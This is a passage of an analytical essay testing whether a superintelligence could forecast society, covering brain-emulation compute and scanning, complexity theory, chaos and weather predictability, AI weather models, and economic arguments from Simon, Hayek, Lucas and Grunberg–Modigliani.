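In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match what a human brain can do. At that rate, matching eight billion brains would take 8 × 10^24 operations a second.

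Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, which matches about one brain by Carlsmith's central estimate. Together, the chips could then run about 15 million brains, roughly the population of greater Istanbul. The other figures here follow from these estimates and from Lloyd's.

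| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| The world's AI chips around the end of 2025 | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| Eight billion brains in real time, at 10^15 each | 8 × 10^24 |
| The same brains, with 30 years simulated in a month | 3 × 10^27 |
| Eight billion brains in real time, at 10^21 each | 8 × 10^30 |
| Lloyd's limit for one kilogram of matter | 5 × 10^50 |

The shortfall in the second row is a factor of about 530. Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that pace the world would close the gap in a little over five years. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth to chips that deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year and to spending on chips, which grows about 2.5-fold a year. Spending can't grow that fast forever, and with better chips alone, closing the gap would take about 15 years. Electricity is another constraint, since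 eight billion H100s would draw over five terawatts, more than the world's power stations produce on average today.

Real-time emulation would also not help a forecaster, because the emulated society would reach 2050 at the same moment as the real one. The machine would have to run 360 times faster than real time to simulate thirty years in a month. It would also need many runs to estimate probabilities, as weather forecasters do when they run their models repeatedly from slightly different starting points.

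Carlsmith's central figure may be too low for this purpose. He estimated the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks as well as a brain does, and reproducing a particular person, with that person's memories and habits, could take much more. Even for the tasks, he gave a chance of just under 10 per cent that more than 10^21 operations a second would be necessary. But all the figures for brains are far below the limits of physics. After several decades of industrial growth, a superintelligence might well have enough computing power to emulate everyone alive, so a shortage of computing power may not support the first premise indefinitely.

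### Measuring the starting state

The harder problem may be finding out what to emulate. A computer that could run eight billion brains would still need data on how each one is wired and what state it is in.

In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The tissue contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses (the connections between neurons), and the images took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger. At the same resolution, images of one brain would take up more than 10^21 bytes, and images of eight billion brains would take up about 10^31.

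Storing the data might be easier than collecting it. The tissue came from a patient having brain surgery, and the researchers cut it into thousands of thin slices. Nobody can scan a living brain at that resolution. A map of slices also doesn't show which cells were active at a given moment, so the emulation would start with the person's wiring but without their current thoughts. The scans would also have to be nearly simultaneous. If they took a year, the first ones would be out of date by the end, because people would have changed jobs and fallen out with relatives.

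A superintelligence could no doubt invent better scanners. It would still have to build them and persuade or force billions of people to use them, and doing so would change the society it was trying to measure. Besides brains, it would have to measure viruses, ageing bridges and the weather, which all affect what people do. Chaos would then magnify any errors in the measurements.

The forum post *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* makes a similar case about the past. It expresses doubt that any computer will ever work out, to five decimal places, how warm the air was 500 feet above a certain spot on the ocean when the apple hit Newton's head. Another participant replied that good guesses don't require an exact reconstruction. That participant doesn't know what a neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday, but can say he was more likely to be thinking about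 his own family than about someone else's. A superintelligence could make far more refined guesses of this kind. The poster accepted that this answered the original objection, which was to proposals for specifying an AI's goals, but still denied that an exact simulation was possible.

The reply is a good one, and it suggests that a sensible machine would use records of what people buy, write and search for instead of brain scans. Such records are much cheaper to collect and, for most forecasts, probably more useful. But a model based on them is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it leaves out most of what goes on in people's heads.

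### Hard problems and good approximations

Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, provides another argument for the first premise. One example is simulating quantum matter exactly on an ordinary computer. Each extra two-state particle doubles how many numbers the computer has to track. For 300 particles it needs about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than Lloyd's count of bits in the universe. A computer a million times more powerful could handle only 20 more particles. A quantum computer would do far better, but it would still face the limits on speed and measurement.

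Some critics extend this reasoning to intelligence in general. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reconstructs their argument in order to reject it. The critics argue that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to classes of problems that become intractable as the problems get larger. The best agent could therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so it would gain only slightly greater rewards and make little difference to the world.

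Gwern considers each of these premises doubtful or false. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, and practical problems seldom require either. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is intractable in the worst case. Yet people have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible.

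Complexity theory also ignores constant factors by design. Careful programming and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster without changing the class of the problem it solves. Sometimes people can change the problem itself. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. In the freight example, a government might give driverless lorries their own lanes, so that they would have less need to predict what human drivers will do.

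Genewein and colleagues similarly count complexity among the real limits on a superintelligence, but they note that these limits often describe the worst case and that approximate methods can perform well with far less computation.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that complexity will keep AI weak, but it barely weakens the first premise, because the approximations it recommends are not exact copies. It also relies on a kind of proof that social forecasters don't have. Mathematicians can prove that no route is shorter than a certain length, so they know their world tour is within 0.0474 per cent of the best one. No comparable calculation can show how close a thirty-year forecast for a freight town is to the truth. Forecasters can test their model on towns that declined in the past, but driverless lorries played no part in those declines.

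## Chaos and the prediction horizon

Suppose a machine had the exact laws of physics, unlimited computing power and a subject small enough to emulate. To make a forecast, it would still have to measure the subject's starting state, and every measurement contains some error. Often the error hardly matters. A clock that is a minute slow today will be about a minute slow next week. But in a chaotic system, the error grows until even a perfect simulation gives badly wrong answers.

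### How fast errors grow

The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average rate of this growth. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ apart, then after a time t the distance between them is roughly

δ × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718. In a chaotic system λ is positive. If λ is 0.1 per day, for example, errors double about every seven days. The formula holds only while the error is small. Eventually the two copies differ as much as any two states picked at random, and the gap stops growing.

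If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful until δ × e^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of the measurement error δ, so every tenfold improvement in measurement extends it by the same amount, 2.3/λ. Heninger and Johnson describe this as a logarithmic return on precision.

The exponent matters much more, since halving λ doubles the horizon. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but that errors take about five million years to grow by a factor of e, so astronomers can ignore the chaos when they predict next century's eclipses. To show that chaos limits a forecast, one therefore has to estimate λ as well as show that it is positive.

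### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger describes a simplified pinball machine in a post for AI Impacts, the research group that published his essay with Johnson. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm. The gaps between the disks, L, are 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball is off course by a tiny sideways distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a surface whose angle differs by at least d/R from the one the player expected. The bounce doubles this difference, so the ball leaves at an angle wrong by at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least 2L/R × d, which is 5d. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

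An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a disk might miss it completely. The horizon formula gives the figures for other errors:

| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
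| The width of an atom | 11.9 |
| A millionth of that width | 20.5 |

Each millionfold improvement in measurement buys only about 8.6 more bounces.

Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, on the grounds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents the ball's position from being known more precisely than the width of an atom. This overstates the principle's effect. The principle limits the precision of position and momentum together, so a heavy ball can have a very precise position with little uncertainty in its speed. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the limit is nearer 10^−17 metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. Twelve is still a sensible practical limit, since the ball and disks are themselves bumpy at the scale of atoms. The correction also supports Heninger's main point, because a roughly ten-millionfold gain in precision adds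 only about ten bounces.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) finds the same pattern in a one-line equation. Each second, a number x becomes x² − 1.9. If x starts at 0.5 and the measurement is wrong by the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this to 74 seconds. In one example of three bodies moving under each other's gravity, the horizon is 1,865 seconds with atomic precision. It increases to 10,394 seconds with a precision of 10^−35 metres, about the smallest length physicists consider meaningful.

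The paper's conclusion that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning is too strong. The examples show that better measurement improves a forecast only slightly when the forecaster already has the right equation and an extremely precise measurement. People who forecast social change have neither. Most of their errors probably come from bad models, and a machine with a better model could make much better forecasts than they do before it reached any limit set by chaos.

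### Lorenz's argument about the weather

Under the horizon formula, a forecaster can in principle always gain another week by measuring precisely enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this isn't true of the weather. He proposed that some fluids have a finite horizon that can't be extended by reducing the initial error, unless the error is removed completely. This is a stronger claim than his famous result of 1963. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that the 1963 equations could not have shown such a limit, because they don't describe how flows of different sizes affect each other.

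The argument depends on two properties of the atmosphere. The first is that errors in small motions, such as gusts, spread to larger ones, such as storms. The second, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that errors double faster in smaller motions.

Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes four days to spread from eddies 1,000 km wide to eddies 2,000 km wide. Suppose also that each step down to eddies half as wide takes 63 per cent as long, which is the ratio in a common type of turbulence. The step from 500 to 1,000 km then takes 2.5 days, the step from 250 to 500 km takes 1.6 days, and so on. Even with infinitely many steps, the total is only

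4 + 2.5 + 1.6 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 11 days

If forecasters could observe eddies 1 km wide instead of 2 km wide, they could predict about an hour further ahead, because errors take about that long to spread from the smaller eddies to the larger ones.

Meteorologists widely accept the theory but have doubts about Lorenz's model. Its equations describe a two-dimensional flow, but the results Lorenz emphasised assume a turbulent flow with a lot of energy in small eddies. If energy fell steeply enough as eddies got smaller, errors in small eddies would no longer double faster than errors in large ones, and there might be no finite limit to how far ahead the flow could be predicted. Lorenz (1975) also pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability eventually decays but doesn't give the rate.

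*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report, in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. But if the doubling time stayed constant, each halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by five days, so a doubling time alone can't establish a limit.

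Later experiments provide better evidence. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues used the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divides the world into cells about 9 km wide. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six start dates, with slightly different starting states. The differences were as large as the errors in current measurements in one set of runs, and a tenth as large in the other. Shrinking the differences tenfold extended useful forecasts by at most five days, from about 10 days to about 15.

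One case was a cold surge that hit northern Europe in January 2016. Fifteen days ahead, one of the runs with slightly different starting conditions predicted slightly mild weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States. Actual temperatures across most of the United States were normal or a little warm.

These experiments assume the model is perfect and measure how quickly its own forecasts diverge, so the result depends on how realistically the model spreads errors. The team could do only one pair of runs on a more detailed American model with 3 km cells. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments, which led to a published *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). Practical forecasting has improved steadily. Zhang and colleagues note that thirty years earlier, useful forecasts reached only seven days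 ahead.

### Thirty-day forecasts with hindsight

AI models trained on records of past weather now rival or beat the best physics-based models at forecasts up to about ten days ahead. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit.

Vonich and Hakim used hindsight to correct the starting states of forecasts for 732 start times in 2020. They ran each forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and on average they cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and were still detectably better than chance at 33 days.

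Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting state should produce a forecast that tracks the real atmosphere any longer than that. They accept that nobody knows how to find such a state in real time.

The result is weak evidence about how far ahead anyone can forecast, because the 27.5 days fall within the 32 days of weather that the starting state was fitted to. In a chaotic model, tiny changes at the start make large differences later, so someone who already knows the outcome can choose changes that push the model towards it. The forecasts fitted to only 14 days of weather still beat ordinary ones until about day 30, but a forecast that is nearly right on day 14 should do well for some time afterwards.

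The adjusted starting states may also compensate for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), reports that adjusting GraphCast itself improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state, so an improved forecast doesn't show whether the original error was in the measurements or in the model. They partly separated the two by accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast.

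### Missing butterflies

AI models may also not be the right tool for testing Lorenz's limit. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that tiny errors grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather, with no sign of the rapid early growth that produces a finite limit.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* compared six AI models with a physics-based model detailed enough to represent storm clouds. Each AI model made five forecasts from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement error. None of the AI models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors did not grow rapidly at first. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise. For some models, the result depended on which type of chip ran the program.

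Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts do somewhat better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran 50 forecasts with each of four such models, all from the same start date. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast initial growth at small scales. Only one model could be tested on that growth at scales of about 400 km, because the other three began with errors that were already as large as they could get at those scales.

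In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that learning from weather records makes a model less realistic but better at forecasting. The records leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow fastest, so the model learns only the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather.

To test this, they trained 12 neural networks on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, giving some networks more of the detail than others. The network given all the detail reproduced the rapid growth of errors well, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network given only the slow variables at widely spaced times. They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by different amounts of time. Its forecasts were useful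 for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, although errors grew more as they do in physical models with the one-hour steps. A simpler possible explanation for the Pangu-Weather result is that the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can introduce an error at each one.

If the explanation is right, AI models can't show that the butterfly effect has little influence on real weather, because their training data left most of the effect out. But the explanation weakens the bounded-simulation argument in one respect, because it implies that leaving out detail can improve a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from data alone would need about 10^30 years of records. Current models use about 40. The size of that error is a reason for caution about claims that a superintelligence would need impossible amounts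 of data to forecast something.

### Weather and climate

A system's *trajectory* is the particular course it takes, such as the weather. Its *statistics*, such as the climate, describe how often it is in each condition. If x is repeatedly replaced by x² − 1.9, nobody with an imperfect measurement can say what x will be after five minutes, but it will certainly be between −2 and 2.

Some recent weather models exploit this difference. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a model that ignores fine detail and forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It forecasts about as well as ECMWF's physics-based system, and does better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reports similar skill from a model trained on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model. Real records cover only a few decades, so simulation partly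 replaced waiting for data. The simulated years were useful because the model that produced them had already learned from real weather.

But good short forecasts don't guarantee good statistics. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year. Some forecasts became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some lost the seasonal cycle.

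Even with a good model, the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways this can happen. A *multistable* system can settle into any of several long-run patterns, depending on its starting state. If that state is close to the boundary between two patterns, a tiny error can make the forecaster predict the wrong one. In a *non-stationary* system, the statistics change unpredictably over time, so a forecaster who knows how often something happened in the past still doesn't know how often it will happen in the future. Heninger and Johnson add that some patterns may survive even in these cases, and that a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed.

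A system's statistics can also change because something outside it changes. Lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe this in Lorenz's equations for a fluid heated from below. As the heating increases, steady circulation gives way to chaos, and ranges of heating that produce chaos alternate with ranges that produce regular cycles. Data from one range would not show what happens in the next.

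A major new technology is an outside change of this kind, so past declines may be a poor guide to how driverless lorries will affect towns. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that simple data-driven models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to such a change, even though leaving out detail helps with ordinary forecasts. This supports the third premise of the bounded-simulation argument better than the butterfly effect does.

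### Are brains and societies chaotic?

Heninger and Johnson report that individual neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in living sense organs can all behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. It is an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. It is also unclear whether atomic-scale uncertainty grows until it affects what a person does or dies out at some level in between.

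Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which could also make people harder to manipulate. They argue that chaos could also make a brain much harder to emulate. If a neuron is chaotic, there may be no simple summary that can adequately replace it in the emulation, and the programmer would have to simulate its proteins, and perhaps even its atoms.

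This is plausible for exact thoughts but much less so for behaviour in general. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, whatever their neurons are doing. Brains must suppress many small errors to produce reliable behaviour from unreliable parts.

There is less evidence about societies. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* lists population dynamics, economics and models of the stock market among chaotic systems. But a chaotic model of an economy doesn't show that the economy itself is chaotic. To estimate λ directly, a researcher would need to find many times when a society was in almost the same state and measure how quickly its later histories diverged. Societies don't repeat themselves closely enough for this, and the effects of outside shocks would be hard to tell apart from the growth of small initial differences.

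Some social events are sensitive to small causes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But chaos requires small differences to keep growing, and many social differences shrink instead. If one bakery closes in a busy street, for example, another may well open.

Societies inherit unpredictability from the weather. In the freight example, if the crash that leads to the law on cab attendants happens on an icy night, nobody could have predicted its date years ahead. But a forecaster might predict roughly how many serious crashes there will be over ten years, and that one of them will probably lead to calls for a new law. The strong reading of the bounded-simulation argument would need evidence that such broad outcomes are also chaotic, with errors that grow substantially within a few decades, and no such evidence seems to exist.

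### Steering a chaotic system

An unpredictable system may still be controllable. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern. That year, another group used their method to control a metal ribbon that was bending chaotically in a magnetic field.

Repeatedly replacing x with x² − 1.9 shows how this works. If x starts at a particular value, about −0.966, it stays there, because squaring that value and subtracting 1.9 gives the same number again. Any small error almost doubles at each step, so without correction x soon moves away. A controller can wait until x comes within 0.01 of this value, which may take a few hundred steps. At each step after that, it subtracts this value from x and adds 1.93 times the difference to the next x. The first correction is at most about 0.02 and cancels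 nearly all of the error, so later corrections are even smaller.

The controller doesn't need precise measurements. If its readings are accurate to 0.001, x stays within about 0.002 of the target for as long as the controller keeps working. A forecaster who had the same readings but only watched would lose track of x after about 12 steps. The controller does better because each new measurement replaces the old one before the error has had time to grow.

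Good pinball players do something similar. Heninger observes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that brings it back to them, so it spends little time among the disks. He takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill, since players have to avoid the chaotic parts of the board. But it also means a player can score consistently well without being able to predict 13 bounces.

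This kind of control requires knowing how the system responds to a push near the target and being able to push in the right place. The target must be a pattern that the system can nearly sustain by itself, so the controller can't choose just any outcome. In the 1990 method, the system must also come close to the target without help, which a society may never do. A single push is not enough, because causing a particular storm next month by disturbing the air today would require an accurate forecast for the whole month.

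The controller must also react before errors grow too large. In the example, an error would grow about 27-fold during a delay of five steps, and about 700-fold during a delay of ten, which is far too much for small pushes to correct. A government trying to steer the effects of driverless lorries faces the same problem if a town's decline takes ten years to show up in the figures. A superintelligence with better data might notice the decline sooner, but whether that would be soon enough depends on how fast errors grow in a society, which nobody has measured.

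## Modelling part of an economy

Every economic model leaves something out. Economists who study haulage usually take the price of diesel, interest rates and the law as given, and their forecasts are often useful anyway. The second premise of the bounded-simulation argument is that a superintelligence would also have to rely on partial models, and the third is that new technology has its effects through whatever those models leave out. How much an omission matters depends largely on how strongly the omitted part affects the part being modelled.

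### Weak links

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon describes a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, while flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but some rooms are still much warmer than others. After a few days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

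Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Things within one part affect each other strongly, but the parts affect each other only weakly. Over short periods, each part behaves almost as if the others didn't exist. Over long periods the others matter, but only as aggregates. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room, rather than one per cubicle, is enough to predict how the temperatures will change. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) derives this behaviour for linear systems, in which each quantity's next value is a weighted sum of present values. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) finds similar results for a class of nonlinear models of prices.

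Simon thought economies mostly fit this description, because the price of a commodity depends on a few other commodities and on a few aggregates, such as the average price level. He made an exception for consumption, because households buy from almost every industry. For example, drivers who lose their wages to driverless lorries spend less on food, cars and haircuts, so the lorries also affect businesses that have nothing to do with freight.

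Fisher and Ando (1962) explain in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* that a modeller can reach any accuracy short of perfection if the links are weak enough. The theorem doesn't establish whether the links in a real economy are that weak. Fisher and Ando also point out that the social sciences rely on weak links, because each discipline takes as given what another one studies.

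### Two sectors over twenty years

Suppose x measures how far freight activity is above its normal level, and y does the same for warehousing. Next year's values, x′ and y′, are

x′ = 0.9x + 0.2y

y′ = 0.2x + 0.9y

Each year, each sector loses a tenth of its own boost but gains a fifth of the other's, because cheap freight makes warehouses more useful and busy warehouses need more freight. Driverless lorries give freight an initial boost of 1, while warehousing starts at its normal level.

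A model of freight alone leaves out y and predicts x′ = 0.9x. Another shortcut is to track only the total, x + y, which grows by 10 per cent a year, and assume that freight is half of it.

| Years after the boost | Freight alone | Half the total | True value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

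The freight model is exactly right in year one, because the boost has not yet had time to return from warehousing, so a one-year test would reveal no error. After year three, freight activity starts growing, but the model predicts that the boost will fade away. By year ten it predicts 0.35 when the true value is 1.31, and by year twenty it predicts 0.12 when the true value is 3.36.

This is how the third premise is supposed to work. But the crude total, though badly wrong in year one, is within about 1 per cent of the truth by year ten. A forecaster can therefore foresee an effect that runs through a sector they haven't modelled in any detail. *Approximate and Almost-Exact Aggregation in Dynamic Stochastic Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (Reiter, 2009) shows that economists can sometimes do this with much larger models, replacing many different households or firms with far fewer variables and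 losing little precision. Its examples treat the aggregate variables as linear, which suits small disturbances better than large ones.

The freight model also stays accurate for longer when the link is weaker. If c is the strength of the link, the model stays within 10 per cent of the truth for about 0.4/c years, which is two years when c is 0.2 and twenty years when c is 0.02. The forecast therefore lasts ten times longer when the link is ten times weaker, whereas in a chaotic system a measurement ten times more accurate adds only a fixed amount of time. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) works out how the error depends on the strength of the links in more general systems.

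The forecaster may not need data on warehousing. In this example, next year's freight figure is always 1.8 times this year's minus 0.77 times last year's. Someone with four consecutive accurate freight figures can work out those two multipliers and forecast freight perfectly, without knowing that warehouses exist. But small errors in the figures can change the forecast a lot. If the fourth figure is recorded as 0.827 instead of 0.837, the forecast for year twenty falls from 3.36 to about 0.95.

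A superintelligence with long records could average out such errors and detect many links that people have missed. New links would be harder to detect. If warehouses respond this strongly only because the lorries are driverless, older records contain no sign of the response. Similarly, Understanding AI points out that no simulator can track every atom of a rocket, but engineers who don't yet know how the rocket might fail can't be sure which details they can safely leave out.

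### Knowledge scattered among millions of people

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not run an economy sensibly, because without markets they would have no prices for comparing costs. This began the *economic calculation debate*, about whether anyone could know enough to plan an economy from the centre. Oskar Lange, who defended planning, argued in an essay published posthumously in 1967 that a computer would now solve the necessary equations in less than a second.

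Friedrich Hayek, the best-known opponent of planning, objected instead that the real difficulty was gathering all the relevant facts, which he thought was sometimes impossible. He said in his 1974 Nobel lecture that computers should make prediction easy once someone had gathered them (quoted in Rust, 1997, *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*).

In a 1945 essay, Hayek described a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty. The shipper's knowledge is local and soon out of date, and no statistical office collects it. Markets can still use such knowledge because prices summarise what many people know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

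This obstacle is smaller than it was in 1945. Hauliers now record their half-empty journeys in databases, and a superintelligence could read prices like anyone else. A forecaster also needs much less information than a planner, who has to decide where every lorry goes. But prices exist only for things that people already trade, so a superintelligence couldn't look up what a warehouse beside a motorway full of driverless lorries will rent for in thirty years.

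The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has applied Hayek's argument to AI. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes one of his examples, a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how the families would fare. According to the article, the models did only slightly better than chance. The contest's organisers instead compared the entries with a simple model that used four facts about each family, and reported in 2020 that the best entries only slightly beat it.

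The contest is good evidence that individual lives are hard to predict from surveys, but averages are often much easier to predict. Sunstein concedes that AI may forecast better than people under some conditions, and that with rich enough data it might give accurate probability ranges. He denies only that those ranges will always be narrow enough to be useful. This supports the weak reading of the bounded-simulation argument but not the strong one.

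In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes the bolder claim that some facts about markets don't exist until people trade. Suppose driverless vans could bring a hot meal to a remote farmhouse at midnight. The farmer has never had to decide what that would be worth, so there may be no answer yet to collect. Reed concludes that an AI confined to a data centre could not become good at most economic tasks, because learning more from each piece of data doesn't help if there is no relevant data.

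Reed calls this part of the argument speculative, and it is probably too pessimistic about predicting the farmer's choices. People in cities already pay for meals at midnight, and a forecaster could adjust for the farmer's income and habits. The argument is more convincing about choices that depend on earlier ones. What the farmer will pay in 2050 may depend on whether the village pub has closed by then, which depends on what the neighbours chose to buy in the 2030s.

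### Other machines in the market

A superintelligence might not be the only AI in the economy. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) that no AI will ever organise a modern economy perfectly, because firms and individuals will use AIs too. More computing power helps the planner, but it also makes the economy more complicated. Robson and Tosi add in *AI and Political Economy* that a planning AI would have to model how every other AI models all the others, which they consider impossible.

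One reader of Tabarrok's post objected that you don't need to be as clever as someone to guess what they would like for lunch. Economists already use crude models to predict what people will do without knowing what they are thinking, and a planner could predict other AIs the same way.

Another reader replied with an example of when crude models fail. Suppose the planner's model can't detect differences in value smaller than 1. A thousand factories can each make their product from copper or silver, and copper is better by 0.5 because its leftover scraps are worth keeping. The planner sees no difference between the metals and expects about 500 factories to ask for copper, but all 1,000 do.

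If each factory had decided by tossing a coin, the number asking for copper would almost certainly have been between 450 and 550. Coarse-graining works when small errors cancel out, and here they are all in the same direction. AI could make such shared errors more common, since thousands of firms may use copies of the same system and react to news identically. But a forecaster with access to that system could ask it how it would react.

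Tabarrok's argument also assumes that no AI will be far ahead of the rest. To a machine with a large lead, the other AIs might be no harder to predict than people are. Even if perfect planning is impossible, as he concludes, good forecasts could still be possible.

### Policies and forecasts that change behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare policies. Those models relied on patterns in people's past behaviour. But people act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change those patterns. This is known as the *Lucas critique*.

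Suppose a government has offered hauliers a one-year grant for buying new lorries three times, and sales rose by 30 per cent each time. A model fitted to this record would predict that a permanent grant would raise sales by 30 per cent every year. But most of the extra sales came from hauliers who bought a year early to get the grant, which they would have no reason to do if it were permanent.

Lucas wanted economists to predict the effects of a new policy by modelling what people want and what constrains them, and working out from this how they would respond. A superintelligence might do this far better than economists can. But it would still be hard to predict how people would respond to a technology that changes what they want, as cars did when they made it normal to live miles from work.

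Forecasts can change behaviour too. A solvent bank may fail because someone credible predicts that it will and its customers rush to withdraw their money. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that this effect, called *reflexivity*, does not make accurate public forecasts of society impossible.

Suppose a forecaster announces that a freight town will lose F per cent of its people. With no forecast, or a forecast of zero, the town would lose 30 per cent. Each percentage point in the forecast alarms the council enough to prevent half a point of the loss, so the actual loss is

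R(F) = 30 − 0.5F

A forecast of 30 per cent is wrong, because the town then loses only 15 per cent. But a forecast of 20 per cent comes true, since 30 − 10 = 20.

A correct public forecast is any value of F for which R(F) = F. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one exists whenever R is continuous and stays within fixed limits. In this example, both the forecast and the loss must lie between 0 and 100 per cent. At F = 0 the actual loss can't be less than the forecast, and at F = 100 it can't be more. If R has no jumps, the two must be equal at some value of F from 0 to 100.

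Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the town will lose 30 per cent of its people without a rescue and 5 per cent with one, and parliament will rescue it only if the forecast loss is 25 per cent or more. A forecast below 25 per cent leads to a loss of 30 per cent, and a forecast of 25 per cent or more leads to a loss of 5 per cent, so any number the forecaster publishes will be wrong. The forecaster could still truthfully state the loss with a rescue and the loss without one.

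There may also be several correct forecasts. A prediction that a bank will survive and a prediction that it will fail might each come true if a trusted forecaster published it. The forecaster would be predicting events and also steering them by choosing which forecast to publish.

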